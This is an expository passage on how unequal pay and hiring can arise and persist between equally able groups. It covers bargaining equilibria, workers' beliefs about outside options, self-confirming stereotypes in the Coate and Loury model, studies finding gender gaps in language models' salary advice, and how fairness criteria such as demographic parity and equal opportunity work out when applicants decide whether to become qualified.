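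Let δ be 0.9 and τ be 0.2, and let both types be equally common. The first condition holds because 0.2 is below 0.426. Shares of 0.3 and 0.8 for the firm meet the other conditions.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest share the firm can have | 0.144 | 0.089 |
| Highest share the firm can have | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |
| Firm's share in this equilibrium | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Candidate's share | 0.7 | 0.2 |
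| Candidate's outside option | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The firm gets 0.55 on average, so its own outside option is 0.11.

A type 2 candidate accepts the firm's customary offer of 0.2 because, if she refuses, the firm walks away and she is left with 0.04. The firm's threat to walk away is credible because it would gain nothing by staying. She would make the next proposal and offer the firm 0.122, which is worth 0.11 after a round's delay, the same as its outside option.

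If the firm breaks the custom by offering her only 0.1, she refuses, because she can claim 0.878 in the next round, which is worth 0.79 to her now. The firm would then end up with 0.11 instead of 0.8, so it keeps to the custom. She has a similar reason not to ask for more. If she proposes 0.5 for herself, the firm refuses and leaves her 0.044 in the next round, which is worth 0.04 to her now.

A type 1 candidate can make the same threats. She would also refuse a substandard offer and expect 0.79, but for her any offer below 0.7 is substandard. The type 2 candidate cannot raise her pay by demanding 0.7 too, because firms would treat that demand from her as a breach. She is also right to expect only 0.2 from other firms.

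These strategies require negotiators to agree very exactly on what is customary. A type 2 candidate who refuses 0.2 gets 0.04, while one who refuses 0.19 gets 0.79. Real negotiators are unlikely to share such an exact cutoff, although they may well share a rough sense of what people like the candidate usually accept.

The shares apply to the surplus, not the whole wage. If a candidate needs at least $90,000 to make a job worthwhile and the surplus is $10,000, the two types earn $97,000 and $92,000, a difference of about 5%.

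### Whether a fairness measure would detect the gap

The model does not explain why one type would consist mostly of women or of a particular racial group. Kamp and Fish suggest that social norms could be the reason, for example if women follow a norm against negotiating for higher salaries. If types do correspond to groups, a firm that offers 0.7 to one group and 0.2 to the other violates demographic parity in its offers, and an auditor could see this from the firm's records alone.

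Kamp and Fish concede that standard measures could detect such a gap, but they doubt that equalising the shares would last, because everyone in the model was equally entitled to the surplus from the start and inequality arose anyway. However, shares of 0.5 for everyone also satisfy the theorem's conditions. If a regulator enforced equal pay until everybody expected it, no firm or candidate would gain by returning to the old custom. The theorem does not cover how customs change, so it gives no reason to expect such a policy to succeed or fail.

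The same market has another equilibrium that comparisons between groups would miss. In it, the firm keeps 0.9375 with every candidate and leaves each of them 0.0625. All candidates receive the same offer, as in Fish and Stark's example of a low wage for everyone, but here nobody has a false belief. The candidates could just as well get 0.9375 each, because the model gives neither side a built-in advantage.

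### Learning to accept less

Theorem 1 shows that unequal equilibria exist, but not which equilibrium a market will reach. If firms treat both types alike, any split between those two extremes is an equilibrium. Kamp and Fish therefore studied how bargainers might learn their strategies, using a simpler game in which one firm and one candidate bargain for a fixed number of rounds and get nothing if they fail to agree.

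Both players use an algorithm called Follow the Regularized Leader. After each round of the game, the algorithm chooses the strategy that would have earned the most against the opponent's past moves, minus a penalty for departing from a fixed reference point. Kamp and Fish prove that, with one kind of penalty, the algorithm does almost as well over time as the best single strategy chosen in hindsight, which gives a self-interested party a reason to use it. Their results on unequal outcomes use a different penalty that is easier to analyse.

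In the one-round version, the firm and the candidate settle on the lowest of three numbers: the firm's initial offer, the candidate's initial minimum and the candidate's reference point. Suppose the firm initially offers 0.5 to two equally able candidates who use the same algorithm and have a reference point of 0.6. The one whose initial minimum is 0.5 gets 0.5, and the one whose initial minimum is 0.2 gets 0.2.

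The outcome also depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. When the firm offers 0.5, a candidate earns the same whether her minimum is 0.5 or 0.1. The algorithm in the paper picks the highest of the equally good minimums, which gives the firm no reason to cut its offer. If it picked the lowest, the firm would soon find that it could pay less.

Starting points can matter even more with two rounds. In one example, the firm initially offers half to each of two candidates, and offers must be in steps of, say, 0.05. One candidate starts by accepting almost anything in the first round and offering the firm everything in the second, and she ends up with 0.05. The other starts by demanding nearly everything in the first round and offering the firm almost nothing in the second, and she ends up with 0.95. In Kamp and Fish's simulations, the algorithm also usually settled on unequal splits in cases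 their proofs don't cover.

They compare the starting points to people's first offers and private valuations, which may depend on past experience or on what people know about their alternatives. The comparison is loose because the algorithm learns after each negotiation what every other strategy would have earned, while job applicants never find this out.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that when language model agents bargained in words, opening offers largely determined the deals, even when an agent knew what the other side valued. Training does not necessarily lead to an even split. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a buyer and a seller trained together ended up bargaining aggressively, on terms that favoured the seller and reduced their combined gains.

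### What workers think other employers would pay

Unequal pay can arise in this model without false beliefs, but such beliefs are common in real labour markets. Jäger, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options*, asked employed Germans how their pay would change if they had to leave their job and had three months to find another in the same occupation. They compared the answers with administrative records for former coworkers who had been unemployed for at least a short time before starting elsewhere. When these records implied a 10% change in a worker's pay, the worker expected a change of only about 1%.

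Workers seemed to assume that other firms paid about what they already earned, which makes people at low-paying firms too pessimistic. Those at firms about a quarter of the way up the pay ranking underestimated their outside option by about ten percentage points. They resemble the candidate in Fish and Stark's game who accepts a low wage because she expects nothing better.

Jäger and colleagues then told a random group of workers the average wage of similar people in an online experiment. These workers revised their beliefs about what they could earn elsewhere. A rise of ten percentage points in that expected wage increased their stated chance of quitting by 2.6 points. The survey measured only intentions, so it is unclear how many of them later quit or got a raise.

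Firms can profit from such pessimism. In a model that Jäger and colleagues built to match their findings, enough pessimism splits a single-wage market into high-wage and low-wage sectors, and the pessimistic workers stay in the low-wage firms. *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options*, a summary of the research published by Microeconomic Insights, suggests two reasons the mistake might last: workers may be reluctant to tell each other what they earn, and firms may avoid advertising high starting wages for fear of antagonising their existing staff.

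Unemployed people tend to make the opposite mistake. Caliendo, Mahlstedt and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy of Job Seekers' Wage Expectations*, surveyed more than 5,000 Germans who had recently lost their jobs and compared their expectations with the wages of similar people who had found work. The job seekers overestimated their next wage by about 17% on average, with errors of about 36% for the tenth with the lowest earning potential and 6% for the tenth with the highest.

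Part of the explanation may be the same in both studies, since the unemployed also expected a wage close to their previous one. That was too optimistic, because losing a job usually lowers pay. But the unemployed who could expect a raise predicted it accurately, unlike the employees in the other study. Perhaps people correct their pessimism once they start looking for work, which would fit Fish and Stark's idea that a false belief lasts because nobody tests it. This is only a guess, because the surveys took place more than a decade apart and used different benchmarks.

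The job seekers who were most optimistic about finding work were actually less likely to find it, possibly because they turned down reasonable offers. We therefore can't assume that poorly paid people generally accept low wages because they underestimate themselves.

### Asking for less and being offered less

*The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality* (Roussille, 2024) connects expectations more directly to pay. On Hired.com, a recruitment site mainly for engineers, candidates must state the salary they want. Firms see this figure and the candidate's résumé before they make an initial salary bid. Among candidates with comparable résumés, women asked for 2.9% less than men. Firms' initial bids to women were 2.2% lower, and their final offers were 1.4% lower.

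Once Roussille took the requested salary into account, the gap in bids disappeared. An auditor who treated the request as another feature of the applicant, and compared men and women with the same features, would therefore find nothing wrong with the firms' bids, but would find the gap if they compared applicants on their résumés alone.

In 2018, the site began to fill in the salary box for software engineers in San Francisco with the median bid that similar candidates had received. Candidates could still change the number. The gaps between men and women in requests, bids and final offers all closed, mainly because women asked for more, and asking for more did not bring them fewer offers. Roussille concludes that women had probably underestimated the market wage. This is strong evidence that the salary figure candidates start from can affect pay, though it comes from well-paid engineers on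 a site where firms apply to candidates.

Better information for workers may do less when unequal pay comes from what employers expect of each other. Tadjfar and Wang (2025), in *Firms Believing Women Get Less Means They Do*, studied job offers to graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Women received offers worth about 3% less than men's for the same occupation at the same employer. They negotiated as often as men and won similar percentage increases, but started from lower first offers. The whole gap was in signing bonuses, shares and other extras, not base salary.

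Tadjfar and Wang explain this with a model in which a few firms discriminate against women. Other firms have no such bias, but they know that a woman's competing offers will probably be lower, so they can hire her for less. Their lower offers then weaken her bargaining position with every other firm. As in Kamp and Fish's market, women's outside options are poor because other firms also offer them less, and no woman can fix this by bargaining harder. Tadjfar and Wang's model needs some firms that discriminate, whereas Kamp and Fish's starts with no bias.

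To test the explanation, Tadjfar and Wang showed 480 recruiters real résumés under either a male or a female name and paid them for accurate guesses about each candidate's offers. The recruiters guessed that women's initial extras would be 4% lower than men's and that their salaries would be the same. These guesses closely match the actual data. But recruiters might know about a pay gap whatever its cause, so the experiment does not prove that employers' expectations produce it.

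Tadjfar and Wang infer that pay transparency and negotiation coaching cannot fully close such gaps. This is compatible with the Hired.com result because that result concerned base salaries, which candidates and firms can compare fairly easily, while the gap among the graduates was in parts of an offer that are harder to compare.

### Salary advice from language models

Many people now get their idea of a reasonable salary from a chatbot. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026) reports that people in the United States send nearly 3 million messages a day about pay. About 40% of these are about what a particular job or occupation pays. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4's estimates closely matched national averages for occupations, so chatbots could correct some of the pessimism that Jäger and colleagues found.

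They could also create new differences. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked four language models to recommend salary targets for job candidates who were identical except for their names and pronouns. All four recommended higher targets for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594. The models also gave higher priority to remote work and parental leave for women, and to shares and relocation assistance for men. Tadjfar and Wang found that women's offers were lower in some extras, including shares.

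Earlier models showed similar patterns. Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked four of these models what opening salary a user should request, and varied the user's sex, ethnicity or migrant status. The recommendations differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons. Women often got lower figures than men, and refugees lower figures than expatriates.

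Born and colleagues did not follow anyone into a negotiation, so the effect on wages is unknown. An effect is plausible, because firms on Hired.com bid less to people who asked for less. A firm could then use the same rule for every request and still pay women less, because the difference arose before they applied.

Candidates who are paid less because of bargaining might not notice. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees. The same item sold for $2.68 more on average when the seller's agent was Claude Opus 4.5 rather than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, a large difference when the median price was $12. Yet the employees rated deals by the two models as equally fair.

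## How an employer's expectations can make equal groups unequal

In the bargaining models, a candidate who accepts a low wage still does the job as well as anyone else. But employers' low expectations can also change how well people do the job. If members of a group expect employers to turn them down, they have less reason to acquire skills, and employers who thought the group was poorly qualified will then be right.

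### From Phelps to Arrow

The theory of statistical discrimination, in which employers use a worker's group as a clue to hidden skill, began with Edmund Phelps in 1972. He started from a difference that exists before any employer makes a decision. In his model, tests and other measures of productivity are less reliable for minority workers. Patty and Penn give an example in which half of the men and half of the women who apply for a job are qualified. Out of 100 men, 40 qualified and 10 unqualified ones pass a test, compared with 30 qualified and 20 unqualified ones out of 100 women. A man who passes therefore has an 80% chance of being qualified, and a woman who passes has a 60% chance. If a bad hire costs the employer twice as much as a good hire earns, the employer will hire only people whose chance of being qualified is at least two-thirds, so it hires every man who passes and no women.

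Kenneth Arrow showed in 1973 that when workers decide whether to become qualified, two groups can end up unequal even if they start out identical and the test works equally well for both. In Arrow's model, employers pay minority workers less for the same work. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, kept wages equal, because unequal pay for the same work is illegal and fairly easy to detect. Employers in their model discriminate less visibly, when they choose whom to put in the better jobs.

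### How the loop works

Coate and Loury imagine many employers and two groups of workers with the same range of abilities. Each worker first decides whether to become qualified, for instance by studying hard or developing good work habits, which is harder for some people than for others. The worker is then randomly matched with an employer, who sees the worker's group and a test result and decides whether to offer the better job, which this section calls hiring. All workers want to be hired, but employers want to hire only the qualified ones.

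The employer's belief about the group determines its hiring standard. Write *p* for the share of the group that it believes is qualified. It hires a person with a given test result if

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (chance of this result if qualified)/(chance of it if unqualified) ≥ (loss from a bad hire)/(gain from a good hire)

The lower *p* is, the better the test result must be.

The standard in turn determines how much a worker gains by becoming qualified:

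reward for qualifying = value of the job × (share of the qualified hired − share of the unqualified hired)

Workers become qualified if this reward exceeds their cost of doing so. If the share who do is *p*, the employer's belief is correct and nobody has a reason to change.

More than one belief can be correct in this sense. Workers have no reason to qualify if the standard is impossibly strict or so lenient that everyone gets the job. The reward for qualifying is highest somewhere in between, so many workers may qualify if the employer's belief leads to a moderate standard, but few of the same workers will if the employer is more pessimistic about them.

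### Forty per cent and twenty per cent

Coate and Loury illustrate the loop with a test that has three possible results: pass, fail and unclear. Only qualified people can pass, and only unqualified people can fail. Suppose the result is unclear for 60% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people. The employer gains 1 from hiring a qualified worker and loses 1 from hiring an unqualified one. The job is worth 1 to a worker. The cost of becoming qualified varies from worker to worker, and in both groups it is spread evenly between 0 and 2.

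Employers hire everyone who passes and nobody who fails, so they only have to decide about applicants with unclear results. If 25 out of 100 applicants are qualified, 15 qualified and 15 unqualified people get an unclear result, and an employer who hired them all would break even. Employers therefore hire people with unclear results only if they believe at least 25% of the group is qualified.

Suppose employers believe that 40% of group A is qualified. They hire the unclear cases, so a qualified member of A is sure of a job and an unqualified one has a 20% chance. Becoming qualified raises a worker's chances by 80 percentage points, which is worth 0.8. Since costs run from 0 to 2, the 40% of workers whose cost is below 0.8 become qualified.

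Suppose employers believe that only 20% of group B is qualified. They reject the unclear cases, so a qualified member of B has a 40% chance of a job and an unqualified one has none. Becoming qualified is therefore worth 0.4. Since 20% of workers have a cost below that, 20% become qualified, and the employers' belief is correct here too.

A worker whose cost is 0.6 will become qualified and get the job if she belongs to group A, but will do neither if she belongs to group B.

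The gap can begin with a small difference in what employers believe about the two groups. If they initially think that 26% of group A and 24% of group B are qualified, they will be lenient towards A and strict towards B. The next set of workers will respond to those standards, and 40% of A and 20% of B will become qualified. Small errors in employers' estimates will not close the gap once it exists, because employers would have to overestimate the qualified share of B by five percentage points before they relaxed their standard for that group.

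Coate and Loury proved a general version of this result. Under mild conditions, several self-confirming beliefs exist whenever the job is valuable enough to workers, or a good hire is valuable enough to employers relative to the loss from a bad one. If no test result is conclusive, the belief that nobody in a group is qualified also confirms itself, because employers hire none of its members and so none of them invest in becoming qualified.

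### Why employers do not correct it

Employers also lose here, unlike the firm in Fish and Stark's game, which profits from a low wage. For every 100 applicants, they earn 28 from group A (40 good hires minus 12 bad ones) and only 8 from group B. Workers in B are worse off than workers in A with the same costs.

Even so, an employer who tried leniency alone would earn less. For every 100 applicants from B, it would hire 12 more qualified and 16 more unqualified people, so its earnings from the group would fall from 8 to 4. Workers don't know which employer they will meet, so one lenient employer hardly changes their incentives. To break the loop, employers would have to act together or the government would have to intervene. The candidate in Fish and Stark's game, by contrast, could discover her mistake by refusing a single offer.

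Employers are right that only 20% of group B is qualified, but they may be wrong about why. An employer who blames a lack of natural ability is wrong about what would happen under a lenient standard, but will see no evidence of this while the standard stays strict. This resembles a self-confirming equilibrium. However, Coate and Loury stress that the loop does not depend on this mistake and would persist even if every employer understood it. The exception is a firm that controls its own workers' incentives. If people learn the skills for promotion during their first years at a company, the company could test its belief by changing its promotion standard.

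The argument is weaker where workers can choose whom to work for. Coate and Loury assume that all employers hold the same beliefs and meet workers at random. If beliefs varied, an employer known to be lenient might attract people from group B, who would then have a reason to become qualified. Coate and Loury leave open whether this competition would eventually remove the stereotype.

Patty and Penn also point out that the model does not explain why employers and workers would attach different expectations to a trait that has no other importance. Past discrimination is one plausible explanation. If schools once excluded group B, fewer than 25% of its members may really have been qualified, and the strict standard could keep the share low long after the schools began admitting them.

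### What the measures detect

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that is qualified | 40% | 20% |
| Share of the qualified hired | 100% | 40% |
| Share of the unqualified hired | 20% | 0% |
| Share of all applicants hired | 52% | 8% |
| Share of hires who are qualified | 77% | 100% |
| Share of decisions that are correct | 88% | 88% |

An auditor who checked only the employer's predictions would find nothing wrong. An applicant with an unclear result has a 67% chance of being qualified if they are from group A and a 43% chance if they are from group B, and the employer estimates exactly those chances. Its estimates therefore meet the first of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions, accuracy within each group. The employer also makes the same share of correct decisions in both groups, with 12 mistakes per 100 applicants in each. Its mistakes in group A are hiring unqualified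 people, while its mistakes in group B are rejecting qualified people.

Equal opportunity reveals the problem, since employers hire every qualified person from A but only 40% of those from B. Demographic parity and predictive parity are also violated. But an employer could be misled by the predictive parity figures. If it saw that all its hires from B were qualified, it might conclude that the group was doing well, when B had to meet a stricter standard.

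Several ordinary measures on the classifier detect this unfairness, even though it comes from interaction. A worker's gain from becoming qualified depends on the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 80 points for A and 40 for B. The equal error rates measure compares these same two rates across groups, so it also picks up the difference in incentives that keeps the groups unequal.

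An auditor can't use the measures to find out what caused the gap. Suppose that 20% of group B were qualified whatever employers did, because its members had no access to training. Employers would choose the same strict standard, and every number in the table would be the same. In that case, a lenient standard would only lead to more bad hires, whereas in Coate and Loury's model it would double the number of qualified people if all employers adopted it. Hardt and colleagues proved that any measure that uses only decisions, outcomes and groups has this limitation.

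The group measures also miss the loop when all groups are stuck in it. If employers believed that only 20% of each group was qualified, they would apply the strict standard to all applicants, and their decisions would satisfy all four group measures. Yet both employers and workers would be better off under the lenient standard. Whether a fairness rule such as a hiring quota would break the loop depends on how it changed the reward for qualifying.

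### One rule for groups that differ

Coate and Loury's loop requires employers to treat the groups differently. If employers apply one standard to everyone, the test works equally well for both groups, and becoming qualified is equally hard for both, then the groups get the same reward for qualifying and become equally qualified. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) extends the model to groups whose qualifications show up differently in their applications. In this version, an institution repeatedly updates its rule to maximise profit, and people decide whether to become qualified based on how the current rule treats their group.

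A single rule can keep such groups unequal. In this example, groups C and D are the same size, and the value of the job and the costs of qualifying are as before. In group C, qualified people score between 50 and 100 on a test and unqualified people score below 50. In group D, the dividing line is 75, perhaps because more people pay for coaching. Scores are spread evenly within each range, and the employer must use one cut-off for everybody.

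| Cut-off | Share of C that becomes qualified | Share of D that becomes qualified |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 33% |
| 60 | 40% | 40% |
| 75 | 25% | 50% |

A cut-off of 50 separates qualified from unqualified people perfectly in group C, so becoming qualified is worth the full value of the job, and half of the group becomes qualified. In group D, a third of the unqualified people get the job too, so becoming qualified is worth only two-thirds of the job's value. The employer has no reason to raise the cut-off to 75, because for every 100 applicants from each group, that would prevent 22 bad hires from D but lose 25 good ones from C.

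A cut-off of 75 is just as durable. It is perfect for D but excludes half of C's qualified members, so fewer people in C bother to qualify, and the employer has less to gain from lowering the cut-off. At 60 the two groups are equally qualified, but the balance is unstable. A slight rise in the share of either group that is qualified makes 50 more profitable, and a slight fall makes 75 more profitable.

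With a cut-off of 50, qualified people from both groups always get the job. Equal opportunity therefore holds even though group D ends up less qualified, and an auditor would have to test for equal error rates to notice the difference. It is less clear whether D has been wronged. Liu and colleagues judge outcomes partly by how many people become qualified, but unqualified members of D have a one-in-three chance of a good job and might prefer this rule to one that makes no errors.

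The inequality can be worse when qualifying costs one group much more. In a related model, Liu and colleagues show that the equilibrium with a rule that suits that group can then disappear, leaving its members with both higher costs and a rule that is poor at recognising those who qualify.

### Separate rules or subsidies

One remedy, where the law allows it, is to use a separate rule for each group. With a cut-off of 50 for C and 75 for D, half of each group becomes qualified. Liu and colleagues proved that when a perfect rule exists for each group, separate rules never reduce the share of any group that becomes qualified, and they raise it for at least one group unless one rule is perfect for everyone.

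Perfect rules are rare, though, and with imperfect ones, treating groups separately can keep one group's qualified share low. Employers in the 40% and 20% example already use separate rules. If they had to apply one standard to two groups of equal size, 30% of their applicants would be qualified, so they would hire all the unclear cases, and group B would rise to 40%. But a common rule can also make things worse. If B made up more than three-quarters of the applicants, employers would apply the strict standard to everyone, and A would fall to 20%.

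Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulations based on the credit scores of about 300,000 Americans. They assumed that people have to invest in becoming able to repay a loan. When the investment required was spread evenly across people, separate rules slightly raised the share of white and Asian borrowers able to repay and slightly lowered it for Black and Hispanic borrowers, by less than three percentage points. Under other assumptions about the investment required, the effects were much larger and depended on how many people were able to repay at the start. They warn that their assumptions may not be realistic for lending, since people can default for reasons they don't control, so the simulations only illustrate what could happen.

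In theory, subsidizing the cost of becoming qualified has a more dependable effect. Even when no perfect rule exists, a subsidy creates an equilibrium in which more members of the subsidized group are qualified.

In the earlier example, a subsidy might not have to be permanent. Suppose the government pays each member of group B who becomes qualified slightly more than 0.1, a tenth of the value of the job. Even under the strict standard, just over 25% of the group will now qualify, so employers will start to hire the unclear cases. The share who qualify then rises to about 45%. If the government later withdraws the subsidy, the share falls only to 40%, which is high enough for employers to keep hiring the unclear cases.

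This works because the example has only two stable outcomes. In general, Liu and colleagues' result does not guarantee that a group will reach the better equilibrium. When they made it much cheaper for Black borrowers to become able to repay, the share who did so swung up and down under separate rules, and its average fell. Under a common rule, large subsidies for one group also reduced the share of people in other groups who became able to repay.

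### Cashiers and biased managers

The investment loop is hard to observe because people acquire skills over years. In *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017) studied a faster way expectations could affect performance. They followed 204 new cashiers in 34 stores of a French grocery chain. Because French law forbids asking about ethnicity, they identified minority workers by name. About 28% of the cashiers had North African or sub-Saharan African names.

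A computer program assigned the cashiers' shifts, and the cashiers could not choose them. The same cashier therefore worked under different managers on different days for reasons unrelated to her performance. The managers took a test that measured how quickly they sorted French and North African names and words for good and bad employees. Managers received a higher bias score if they were slower when North African names shared a side of the screen with words such as "reliable" than when French names did. Two-thirds of the managers showed moderate to severe bias.

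Biased managers might simply be bad at managing. Glover and colleagues therefore compared the change in minority cashiers' performance under more biased managers with the change in other cashiers' performance. For each increase of one standard deviation in a manager's bias, minority cashiers did worse in several ways:

| | Average for all cashiers | Effect on minority cashiers |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | 1.6% of days | 1 percentage point more |
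| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | 0.28 fewer |
| Time between customers | 28.7 seconds | 1.2 seconds longer |

They also left work earlier, mainly because they were less likely to stay after the end of a shift. The stores paid by time worked, and Glover and colleagues estimate that managers' bias cost minority cashiers about 2.5% of their pay. The true effects may be larger, because a person's score on this kind of test varies a lot between attempts.

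Glover and colleagues conclude that biased managers probably interacted less with minority cashiers, who then made less effort. In a later survey, which half of the cashiers answered, minority cashiers were slightly less likely to remember biased managers, and cashiers in general scanned about 1.5 more items per minute under managers they later remembered. Open hostility does not seem to be the explanation. Minority workers did not report that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse registers or breaks, and biased managers were less likely to assign them to cleaning, the least popular task.

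The study does not test whether low expectations discourage people from acquiring skills. A cashier has the same skills whichever manager is on duty, so comparing her work on different days cannot reveal any skills she failed to acquire.

The study does suggest how bias could affect hiring. Over all days, minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well, but on days with unbiased managers, minority cashiers served 9% more customers than majority cashiers. Glover and colleagues' interpretation is that the firm hired only minority applicants who were good enough to match other cashiers despite the bias. They did not observe the hiring standard directly, and the 9% figure rests on only 301 cashier-days. But the difference in education is consistent with this interpretation, since 16% of minority cashiers had studied beyond high school, compared with 5% of the others.

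If this interpretation is right, an auditor who compared the average performance of the firm's minority and majority hires would find them equal and might conclude that the firm had held both groups to the same standard. The comparison would not reveal the higher standard for minority applicants, because the managers' bias had lowered the minority cashiers' performance.

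## What fairness rules do when applicants decide whether to become qualified

Coate and Loury's loop persists because the true positive rate (the share of qualified people employers hire) exceeds the false positive rate (the share of unqualified people they hire) by less in group B than in group A. A fairness rule can break the loop only by making this difference more similar in the two groups.

The fairness measures do this to different degrees. We start from the earlier example, in which 40% of group A and 20% of group B are qualified, and assume the groups are the same size. Employers set the most profitable standard the rule allows, the next applicants respond, and this repeats until nothing changes.

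| Rule | Share of A qualified in the end | Share of B qualified in the end |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 40% | 20% |
| Predictive parity | 40% | 26% |
| Demographic parity | 40% | 40% |
| Equal opportunity or equal error rates | 40% | 40% |

Predictive parity does little here. In group A, 77% of the people hired are qualified, and employers must match that figure in group B. They can do so while hiring some of B's unclear cases, which slightly raises the reward for qualifying. Once 26% of B is qualified, employers would like to hire all the unclear cases, but the rule forbids this because only 64% of the people hired from B would then be qualified. If the government withdrew the rule at that point, the qualified share of B would rise to 40%.

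Demographic parity works better in this example. The employer hires all of B's unclear cases and, for a while, fewer of A's. This doubles the reward for qualifying in B, and after several rounds both groups settle at 40%. With other numbers, the same rule can leave group B less qualified than before.

### The patronizing equilibrium

Suppose qualifying costs each worker half as much as in the first example, a bad hire costs the employer three times what a good hire earns, and group B makes up only 10% of applicants. Without a fairness rule, employers now hire people with unclear results only if they believe at least half of the group is qualified. A lenient standard leads 80% of a group to qualify and a strict one leads 40%, so A can be stuck at 80% and B at 40%.

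Employers hire 84% of group A. Demographic parity requires equal hiring rates, so they must either hire 84% of group B too or turn away people from A. Almost everyone they could turn away from A is qualified, and A is nine times as large as B, so employers lose less by hiring people from B who failed the test. Of every 100 applicants from B, 40 are qualified, so employers fill the other 44 of the 84 places with unqualified people. Since most unqualified members of B now get a job, only 27% of the next applicants from B become qualified. Employers must then hire even more unqualified people, and the qualified share of B eventually settles at 20%.

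| | Group A | Group B before the rule | Group B after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share qualified | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Share of the qualified hired | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Share of the unqualified hired | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Share of all applicants hired | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| Reward for qualifying, if the job is worth 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Coate and Loury called this outcome patronizing. Komiyama and Shimao (2018), in *Comparing Fairness Criteria Based on Social Outcome*, show that it arises when the minority is small and when the test is very accurate. In both cases, employers lose less by accepting a few unqualified people from the minority than by rejecting many qualified people from the majority. In the example, the outcome changes when B makes up about 19% of applicants. If B made up a third, employers would prefer to reject some of A's unclear cases, and both groups would end up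 80% qualified.

The government also cannot withdraw the rule once the market has reached a patronizing equilibrium without bringing back the original gap. Employers would see that only 20% of B was qualified and return to the strict standard.

It is unclear whether the rule harms group B. An unqualified member of B is four times as likely to get a job as an unqualified member of A, and workers in B are better off on average, even after the costs of qualifying. But the rule has made the stereotype about B more accurate. An auditor could miss this problem because the outcome satisfies both equal opportunity and demographic parity, though the unequal false positive rates reveal it.

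### Lenient lending without any change in behaviour

A small minority can also fare badly under demographic parity when nobody changes their behaviour. In Liu and colleagues' lending model, each borrower has a fixed chance of repaying, so a fairness rule affects only who gets a loan. Suppose again that repaying adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 100, and that the bank earns $1 on a repaid loan and loses $4 on a default.

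Suppose 10% of applicants belong to a minority group. In that group, 20% of people have a 90% chance of repaying, 40% have a 70% chance and 40% have a 10% chance. In the majority group, 80% have a 90% chance and 20% have a 50% chance.

| Rule | Share of the minority that gets a loan | Average change in the minority's score |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 20% | +7 points |
| Equal opportunity | 57% | +9 points |
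| Demographic parity | 80% | −8 points |

Under demographic parity, the bank lends to 80% of both groups because it would rather make bad loans to a few minority borrowers than give up many good loans to the majority. To reach 80% of the minority, it must lend to half of the minority applicants who will almost certainly default. Equal opportunity counts only people who would repay, and few of them are among the riskiest applicants, so the bank can meet that rule with fewer loans to the minority. If the minority made up 30% of applicants, the bank would lend to only 60% of each group under demographic parity, and the minority's average score would rise by 9 points.

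Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the groups' scores, demographic parity harms a disadvantaged group if the group is small enough. Equal opportunity is safer when the two groups' score distributions differ only in their average, but in some cases it harms the disadvantaged group while demographic parity helps it. Equal opportunity can even lead a bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule, when people in that group who would repay are already more likely to get a loan than those in the other group.

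Both rules look better if the bank underestimates how many members of the group would repay, because without a rule it would then lend to too few of them.

Lending to someone who defaults causes a different kind of harm from the patronizing equilibrium in Coate and Loury's model. The loan leaves the borrower worse off, whereas an unqualified worker who is hired gets a job she wants. The harm in their model is that fewer workers become qualified because the job is easy to get.

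### Demographic parity only in entry-level jobs

In *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, Hu and Chen (2017) proposed requiring demographic parity only in the temporary labour market, where workers in their model start their careers before moving to a permanent one. Both groups have the same range of ability, but investing in education costs more for members of a group that has done badly in the labour market, because they have fewer resources.

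Suppose firms in the temporary market have 30 places for 80 applicants from group W and 20 from group B. If firms used one standard for everybody, 27 places might go to W and 3 to B, because equally able members of B can afford less education. Under demographic parity, firms hire the top 30% of each group, which gives 24 places to W and 6 to B.

The permanent market has no fairness rule. Firms look only at each worker's record of good and bad results and hire those who consistently make an effort. Because the most able members of B now get a chance to build such a record, the group's reputation improves and education becomes cheaper for its next generation. Eventually, firms that used one standard for both groups would choose 24 people from W and 6 from B, so the rule would no longer constrain them.

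The limited places help explain why Hu and Chen's rule doesn't lead to a patronizing equilibrium. Firms in their model can see how much each applicant invested, and they fill each group's places with people who invested enough. Someone from B who invests nothing will lose her place to someone else from B. In Coate and Loury's model, the employer sees only a test result, and under demographic parity it may have to hire people who failed it.

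Hu and Chen also argue that their rule can make some people better off and nobody worse off. Some members of W lose an entry-level place, but in the model they would not have kept a skilled job in the permanent market. In the first version of their proposal, *Fairness at Equilibrium in the Labor Market* (2017), they thought this result needed only weak conditions. In the later version, the result holds only if firms want more skilled workers than they can find, because otherwise the additional skilled workers from B would lower everyone's wages.

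The rule is predicted to become unnecessary because, in the model, a person's cost of education depends only on her ability and her group's recent performance at work. The groups' costs therefore become equal once their performance does. If group B also had worse schools for reasons unrelated to its members' performance, its costs would stay higher and the rule might have to remain. Hu and Chen did not test the proposal on data from a real labour market.

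### Equal opportunity and equal error rates

Demographic parity can weaken the incentive to qualify because it controls only how many people an employer hires from each group. Equal error rates give qualified people the same chance of being hired in both groups, and do the same for unqualified people, so the reward for qualifying is also the same in both groups. If both groups also face the same costs of qualifying, equal shares of them will qualify.

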